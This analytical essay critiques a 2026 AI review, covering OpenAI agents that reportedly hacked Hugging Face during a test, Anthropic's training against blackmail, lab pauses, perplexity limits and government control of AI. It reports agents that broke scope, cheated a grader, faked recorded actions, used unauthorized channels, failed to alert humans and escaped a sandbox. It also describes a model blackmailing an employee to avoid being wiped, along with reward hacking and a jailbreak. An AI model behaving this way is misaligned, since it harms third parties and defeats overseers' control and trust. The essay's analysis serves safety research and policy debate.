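Benaich writes that some agents recognized that their behavior was unethical and outside their remit but joined anyway. The transcripts support this. One agent reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part. Another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and proposed this to the board. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, although it was probably involved in the hacking. No agent alerted a human, and at most six considered doing so.

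Some agents also ran experiments that could crash their own task, because the results might show the other agents how to cheat. Simple selfishness is a poor explanation for this behavior, which also gives reason to doubt that many separate agents will keep one another in check.

The exact numbers are less certain than they look. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. Agents had also faked some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests. The finding about the grader is more certain, because OpenAI's summary also describes agents that kept attacking days after they had the right flag.

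### A poorly specified objective?

Benaich concludes that "a poorly specified objective can cause harm far beyond the original task". That better describes an agent that does exactly what someone asked and causes damage because the request left something out. In ExploitGym, the problem was that the tasks were impossible, not that they were unclear. The instructions clearly told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise. The agents understood this rule and put enormous effort into getting around it. Letting agents report a task as impossible, and giving them credit for it, might have helped more than a better description of the goal.

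OpenAI's explanation is that the agents cheated, rarely gave up, communicated through unauthorized channels, and adopted one another's goals. It traces much of this to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Agents that had learned to cooperate through an official tool also began to improvise their own channels.

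The phrase "poorly specified objective" describes the model's training better than it describes the test. OpenAI wanted honest solutions but sometimes rewarded any solution that looked honest. Fixing the impossible tasks would remove the immediate cause of this attack, but the model would still have learned to break through obstacles and could do so again when it got stuck on a customer's work.

Clear rules can still help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and harness that its customers use, which encourage it to stay within bounds. The model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of the previous level. This supports Benaich's view, but OpenAI changed the harness as well as the instructions, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop.

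The explanation based on training comes only from OpenAI, which limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded the question of how the behavior arose. OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is hard to reconcile with Axios's report that, within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

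### Was the attack foreseeable?

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this endangers the public and makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He also alleges that its promises about safety are deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

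*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI's own timeline contains a good deal of evidence for this view. When testing resumed on 7 July, agents had already reached the internet and taken over an internal server. OpenAI's on-call staff had also connected the test to an improvised message board eight days before the July outage became a security incident. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but says the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the board was.

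OpenAI, which paused some of its training after the attack, replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, which a court would have to decide.

On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers believe the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of testing because it counts as research.

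### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. It then used AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

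To solve this problem, the provider has to know who is asking, because better filters alone can't tell an attacker from a victim. An attacker may submit malicious code to improve it, a victim may submit the same code to find out what it did, and either can claim to be the victim. Filters also hampered Wijk and colleagues at first, while they were working on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI knew who they were and gave them a version without the filters.

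Hugging Face complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were. It didn't yet know that OpenAI had removed the attacker's restrictions for a test. Wijk and colleagues think the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. So this attack doesn't show that filters hinder only defenders, and Hugging Face writes that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

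Benaich points out the irony of using a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American ones. Being able to download the model mattered more to Hugging Face than where it came from. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so it didn't send the attack data, or the stolen credentials in it, to anyone else in China or the United States. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

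### Should verified defenders get more?

Benaich wants the leading labs to make defensive capabilities "reliably available to customers protecting real systems", and predicts that American labs will launch products for this. A lab could check a company's identity in advance, lift some filters for its security team and keep a record of what the team does. Checking in advance matters because a company under attack can't wait days for approval, and the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend. Anthropic has already given selected security companies access to Mythos Preview for defensive work.

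Attackers could also gain the access meant for verified defenders. The agents entered Hugging Face with credentials that its users had left exposed online, and a thief could use a verified defender's login in the same way. The thief would gain more, because the login would unlock a powerful model with fewer restrictions. A dishonest employee could also misuse the access, or criminals could set up a company that passes the checks.

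The risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. Explaining the log of a past attack gives a criminal little help, especially as anyone can download GLM-5.2 to do the same. Finding unknown flaws is much riskier, because an attacker may need only one, while a defender has to fix every serious flaw the model finds. The best commercial models are also more capable than those anyone can download. It therefore makes sense to let many companies use the models to investigate attacks, but to let far fewer use them to search for new flaws, and to monitor that use closely.

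These limits may not work for long. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon be about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Even so, a few months' head start is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their systems.

### Deliberate misuse of Claude

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but people also use agents to do harm on purpose. Benaich cites Anthropic's September threat report, which describes customers who used Claude to develop malware, carry out surveillance and work on weapons guidance.

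In one case, a group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a team of developers to write guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but Anthropic says the test appears to have failed. The company found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

The failure is only mildly reassuring. A rocket can miss because of its software, motor or fins, so we can't tell from one failed test how good Claude's contribution was. The group also got as far as a test flight, which suggests that Anthropic either didn't notice the work in time or couldn't stop it. We also can't tell from a few detailed cases how common such misuse is, because Anthropic can report only what it detects and will miss people who hide their purpose well.

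### More attacks, but few new methods

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

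Reported breaches have also risen steeply in Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a roughly eightfold rise in the daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't show how many, and a single breach at a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek.

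Cheaper attacks can do more damage even if they aren't novel. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds. If each attempt costs $1,000, a successful attack costs $100,000 on average, and only large victims are worth attacking. If an agent cuts the cost of an attempt to $100, the average falls to $10,000, and many small companies become profitable targets. These companies often have no security team to follow the good practice that the agency recommends.

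The British findings support both sides of the argument about access. Attackers already use open models, so denying defenders commercial ones won't disarm attackers. But access to commercial models is being resold, which shows that people can get around the restrictions, and this would probably happen more if labs gave out versions with fewer filters.

The attack on Hugging Face was more advanced than most of what the agency describes. The agents found several flaws that nobody had known about, so there were no fixes to install. A company can still limit the damage from such an attack by separating its systems, giving each one as little access as possible and watching for unusual activity. If open models catch up as quickly as OpenAI expects, those precautions will matter more, and the agency's finding that ordinary good practice stops nearly all attacks may not hold for long.

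## Safety training and the debate over slowing down

Security measures limit what a badly behaved agent can reach, and training can make bad behavior rarer. In an experiment Benaich calls promising, Anthropic trained a model on documents that explain Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and on stories that illustrate those values. In fictional test scenarios, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

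### The blackmail experiment

In one version of the test, Claude handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with his bosses' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude can accept the decision or threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short public version of the research.

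The full paper is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models, which had only been pre-trained. Anthropic finished pre-training both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have been pre-trained on it.

The researchers trained a base model on AI-written documents. Some discussed the constitution and how Claude behaves, and others were stories about AIs that act well. The researchers then trained the model on a small set of ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation. They trained the comparison model only on the chats.

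One set of about 12,000 stories described what the main character was thinking as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in an argument. None was designed around blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

The researchers also checked whether later training would undo the improvement. They further trained several versions of a small model against harmful behavior, and the versions first trained on the documents kept their lead.

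### Do reasons work better than rules?

Benaich thinks the result suggests that explaining the reasons behind rules helps models apply them in new situations. This is plausible, because a model that has learned only "don't blackmail anyone" gets no guidance when it could sabotage a competing AI to avoid being replaced. Learning that people with legitimate authority are entitled to replace it would give the model a reason to avoid both blackmail and sabotage.

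But the drop from 65% to 19% doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the comparison model got no documents. Testing Benaich's explanation would require a third model, trained on documents that state the same rules without explaining them.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the test, using only answers in which the AI behaved well. In one version, the answers mostly just showed the right behavior, while in another they also discussed the values behind it. The table shows average misconduct across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

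| Additional training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In that training, Claude only advised users who were tempted to break a rule, yet it behaved better when it faced temptation itself. In a broader check of its behavior, it also did better than the models trained on similar dilemmas.

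The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit. Without this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasons, so this isn't a perfect test either. Still, the evidence for Benaich's explanation is fairly good, although most of it comes from experiments he doesn't cite.

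Stories about well-behaved AIs may also work by changing how the model predicts an AI will act, whether or not it learns any reasons. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the test as the opening of a drama and continues it the way science fiction would. Misconduct was higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea. The researchers don't know whether any set of stories about kind AIs would have done as well.

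### What a fictional test leaves open

A 19% failure rate would be far too high for a product. An agent with an independent 19% chance of blackmailing someone in each of ten such situations would have an 88% chance of doing so at least once. But the 19% rate comes from one method used alone, and Anthropic combines several. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test.

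Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar dilemmas, so their blackmail rates of zero are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 and later models were not trained on such dilemmas, which makes their scores more informative. But a model that never blackmails in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and companies run agents many millions of times.

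A model may also behave differently when it suspects that a scenario isn't real. If it takes the scenario for fiction, it may choose blackmail because the plot seems to call for it, even if it would never do so in a real office. It may also behave well only because it thinks the scenario is a safety test and expects to be graded. A falling blackmail rate could therefore mean either that models have better values or that they are better at recognizing tests.

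Benaich leaves open whether the gains hold in real use. Anthropic concedes that its audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. OpenAI attributes much of the attack on Hugging Face to that kind of training. Benaich also warns against relying only on a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing.

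### The labs' pauses

If training can't guarantee good behavior, a lab can slow down while it improves its safeguards. After the July attack, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

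OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives a second reason for slowing down. OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

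Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. Benaich reports that Anthropic described rollbacks and pauses to selected research, and that these differed from OpenAI's in scope and restart conditions.

He then writes that Dario Amodei and lab employees called for slower progress. That describes Amodei's position better than the employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees signed on 28 July, three weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause. Fortune (2026) reports that the statement asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who opposes slowing down today could therefore sign it.

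Benaich sees three practical questions: who can require a pause, what permits a restart, and how anyone can verify compliance.

### Who can require a pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on their own pauses. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches the critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but this commitment is voluntary (Fortune, 2026).

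The Astra case shows how much discretion the promise leaves OpenAI. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might be at the critical level. Some Astra training and testing continued under the strictest security rules, and by 9 September the model was on public rankings. This may have been compatible with the promise, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it.

OpenAI says it wants less of this discretion. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, calls for mandatory federal safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also wants labs to start with voluntary standards before any law passes. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have called for an international body that could slow frontier development. Amodei wants labs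 to coordinate on their pace.

Google DeepMind's and Meta's positions are less clear. DeepMind's head of AI safety and Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but their signatures don't commit the companies.

The main argument for a shared rule is that a lab adopting safety measures alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. A competitor that skips the monitoring can spend that money on research. A rule for all the leading labs would remove this advantage, but only among the labs it covers. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to increasingly approach the level of today's best models. An agreement among a few American companies would therefore allow time to improve safeguards, but it couldn't keep dangerous abilities from others indefinitely.

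### What permits a restart?

OpenAI has a fairly clear rule for pausing a single alarming run. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a serious security violation, staff are supposed to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in June OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

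The rule for restarting a large training program is much vaguer. In August, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs before it began its largest one, but didn't specify how much would be enough. Since the September pause, its frontier training has run without live internet access. This restriction is easier to check, though it concerns the model's environment rather than its behavior.

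On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a more measurable approach. Labs would agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability *p* to the correct token, its loss there is −ln(*p*). Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, and lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

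Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this in a 30 November OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but passing each one would require showing that safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say in the post where the first limit should be.

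Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if someone independent decides when labs may loosen a limit, but it is close to right if each lab decides for itself.

### Would a perplexity limit slow AI down?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a comment from METR that it is a better basis for pacing than the amount of computing, because labs keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Unlike a limit on computing, a limit on perplexity would catch those gains when they improve pre-training.

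A perplexity limit would miss gains made after pre-training, though. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The difference in scores arose after pre-training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit that kept labs from improving pre-training. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. The real slowdown could also be smaller, since labs would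 spend more on other improvements.

Kaplan made this objection in Anthropic's reply on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's explanation of the July attack, that training had rewarded cheating, supports this concern.

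Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, give an example of how a lab could game the limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse, and so stay under the limit, without being much less useful. They still think a temporary limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems and never proposed using perplexity alone.

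### How can anyone check?

Each lab measures its loss on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks the results can't be compared. If one company's code is more repetitive, its model will get a lower loss without being any better. Using the same public text would solve that problem, but labs could train on it. An independent evaluator could keep a common set of texts secret and run every lab's models on it, though the labs would have to give the evaluator access to their unreleased base models.

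Benaich notes that policy proposals now distinguish research on new capabilities from serving existing customers. Pausing only the research would be much cheaper, since a lab could keep its revenue, but the same chips can do both kinds of work. An evaluator would need detailed records to notice that a lab was running experiments on chips it had reported as serving customers. In September, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power, which is a start, but outsiders can't confirm them without such records.

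The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed would track its measurements, verify its safety practices and report incidents. Lehane also supports independent assessment for OpenAI, preferably under federal law, and wants companies to promptly notify anyone whose systems their models break into. But the OpenAI post of 30 November doesn't say who would check that labs respect the limits, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

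Giving evaluators access won't settle this on its own, because a lab may limit what they can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research. An evaluator that finds a violation would also need the right to report it to someone who can order a pause.

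## Government control of AI and national AI programs

In June 2026, a US government directive stopped two frontier models within hours, although no US law sets out when the government may do this. Benaich sees the directive as part of a wider effort by Washington to assert control over frontier AI without owning shares in the labs or holding seats on their boards. His other examples are the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and an executive order on superintelligence. The directive is good evidence for his claim, but the executive order barely supports it.

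### The June export directive

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards.

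Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. Sacks also said that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

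In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no lab could release a new one, since none can rule out jailbreaks. That seems right as a general point, but it doesn't settle how dangerous this jailbreak was, which is hard for outsiders to judge because the directive gave no details of the danger.

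### Does using a model count as an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nobody had used export controls on access to an AI model before.

For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to their home country. But a person who uses Fable doesn't seem to receive any technology. They send a prompt and get an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

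Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The deemed-export rule also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers and so copies some of its abilities. But if object code is exempt even though it can reveal source code, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should be controlled because they can be used for distillation.

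The letter's scope was also odd. It barred people from every country, though one provision it cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for it. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would be unnecessary if the controls clearly covered it already.

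The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never answer the question.

### How access returned

In late June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, among other conditions.

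Benaich concludes that Washington could withdraw critical technology from the rest of the world "with immediate effect". The order didn't require Anthropic to shut out Americans, but the conclusion still holds because foreign users would have lost access anyway. Some of them relied on the models for defense, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss hurt allies' cyber capabilities.

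### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order with nearly the opposite message. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a framework that lets labs give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release but doesn't require them to. Brookings describes the federal approach as voluntary, which seems to contradict Benaich.

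Testimony from July suggests both descriptions are partly right. According to S&P Global (2026), a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the path in the June order. A lab can still decline to share its model, but it now risks getting a letter like Anthropic's.

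This threat supports Benaich's claim better than the shutdown itself, because it affects every lab. But the government has few rules for using this power. Kessler said no other department had reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and none had to. Days before the directive, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a system into law. Until it does, a lab can't know in advance how serious a jailbreak must be for the government to step in.

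### The Pentagon and Anthropic's restrictions

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the department, according to Asplund's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

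The Pentagon has a good case for its position. Elected officials, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters for what the military does. Officers also need to know that a model won't refuse a task halfway through an operation because its developer disapproves.

The case for the restrictions is that "any lawful use" may permit too much. If an agency can legally buy location records for millions of phones, a model could study all of their owners, whereas until recently the agency had the staff to study only a few. Lawmakers who wrote the rules before such models existed never had to decide whether to allow this. The main worry about autonomous weapons is that a model's mistake can kill people if nobody checks the target before the weapon fires. A developer may know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes.

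Courts have reached different results, under different laws, on whether the government may label a company a security risk after it refuses a sale. In August, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

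The majority's reasoning seems to apply to almost any lab, since OpenAI can change its models too. If the ruling stands, the government will have a lot of freedom to choose which labs to exclude, but it still hasn't made Anthropic drop the restrictions. Benaich writes that developers and governments are "contesting who sets the boundaries". That is still accurate, but his essay doesn't mention that both courts had already ruled when he published it.

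### The order on superintelligence

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

For now, SI has the same legal definition as AI. Both terms cover any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, so an email spam filter probably qualifies, though it is very far from what researchers mean by "superintelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump let his social media followers choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

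The one part of the order that could matter gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition of SI for Congress. Laws on research funding and technical standards use the current definition of AI, so a new definition could change what they cover.

Benaich is right that the term "superintelligence" has gone from "a meme in AI circles" to an executive order, but the order gives Washington no new power over frontier models. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day Trump signed the order, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

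A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that may prove more important. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group and that its members include Vance and the treasury secretary. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests the administration sees AI as a security matter, but whether the group increases government control depends on what it is allowed to do.

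### $138 billion in pledges

Other governments have their own reason to worry about control, because they have no vote in Congress and can't sue as easily as an American company can. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Europe as shocked by the June controls. One response is sovereign AI, a state's effort to bring AI computing or models under its own control.

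Benaich counts pledges of about $138 billion across selected sovereign AI programs for access to computing, infrastructure and domestic development. Asplund counted more than $100 billion earlier in the year. The two totals may include different programs, so the difference doesn't show that pledges grew by $38 billion.

In the essay, Benaich doesn't break down the total by country or stage. He notes only that some programs are still in procurement, while others have begun delivering capacity. The stage matters because a government that announces a program still has to budget the money, choose a supplier, find a site and wait for the chips, and a later government can cancel what is left at any of these steps. A pledge may also cover many years. If a country promises $10 billion over ten years and has so far bought $500 million of computing, a total of pledges includes the full $10 billion,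 but the country's researchers can use only the computing already bought.

Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue is a better sign of government spending than the pledges because it counts sales, although Nvidia decides which customers count as sovereign. The company reported more than $30 billion of this revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January. Adding it to the pledges would double-count some money, since part of what was pledged will go to Nvidia. Dividing the revenue by the pledges wouldn't show what share governments have spent, because the revenue covers one year, the pledges cover several, and the customers may not be the governments that made the pledges.

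Benaich also cites the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which shows that countries keep returning to Nvidia to build domestic capacity. Except for the United States, these countries are reducing their dependence on American models by buying American chips. Washington's legal power over chips is much clearer than its power over access to models, because a chip is a physical product that crosses a border. However, chips a country already has keep working after a cutoff, which gives it some time to react.

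### What a domestic data center protects against

Benaich argues in an earlier essay, *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, that owning a data center doesn't give a country control over the models that run there. How well a country could withstand an American cutoff depends on what it runs and where.

| Setup | Likely effect of an American cutoff |
|---|---|
| American closed model on American servers | Stops at once, as Fable 5 did |
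| American closed model in a domestic data center | Probably stops too, because the developer has to obey the order |
| Open-weight model in a domestic data center | Keeps running, but may become outdated |
| Domestic model in a domestic data center with American chips | Keeps running, but new chips may not arrive |

Only the first two setups depend on day-to-day permission, so Benaich's point about data centers is correct for closed models. He thinks a credible alternative requires sustained spending on researchers, computing, energy and successive generations of models. His fairly modest goal for Europe is to have enough capability of its own to keep essential work running through a cutoff, and something to bargain with, such as land with a power supply and data center capacity.

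Some of the European companies in his fund could benefit from such spending, but the argument also faces several objections on its merits.

### Does Europe need its own models?

Perhaps the strongest objection is that Europe can download an open-weight model for free and use it as a fallback, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. A European hospital or ministry could keep one ready, and no government could switch it off. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American models, but they may well be good enough for essential work.

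This objection holds as long as developers keep releasing the weights of good models. If they stop, the models Europe has downloaded will slowly become outdated, and Europe can't quickly build a team that knows how to train new ones. Governments may also hesitate to use a model for sensitive work if they can't inspect how it was trained. Europe could therefore start with downloaded models, which cost little, and train its own as insurance. How much to spend on that insurance depends on how likely open releases are to stop.

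A second problem is scale. The Tony Blair Institute expects frontier development to remain concentrated among a few actors because it takes so much capital, talent and energy. It also argues that countries gain a lasting advantage by adopting AI quickly across their economies. Money that Europe spends on training a second-rate model can't go toward adoption. CNAS (2026) finds that all sovereign models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

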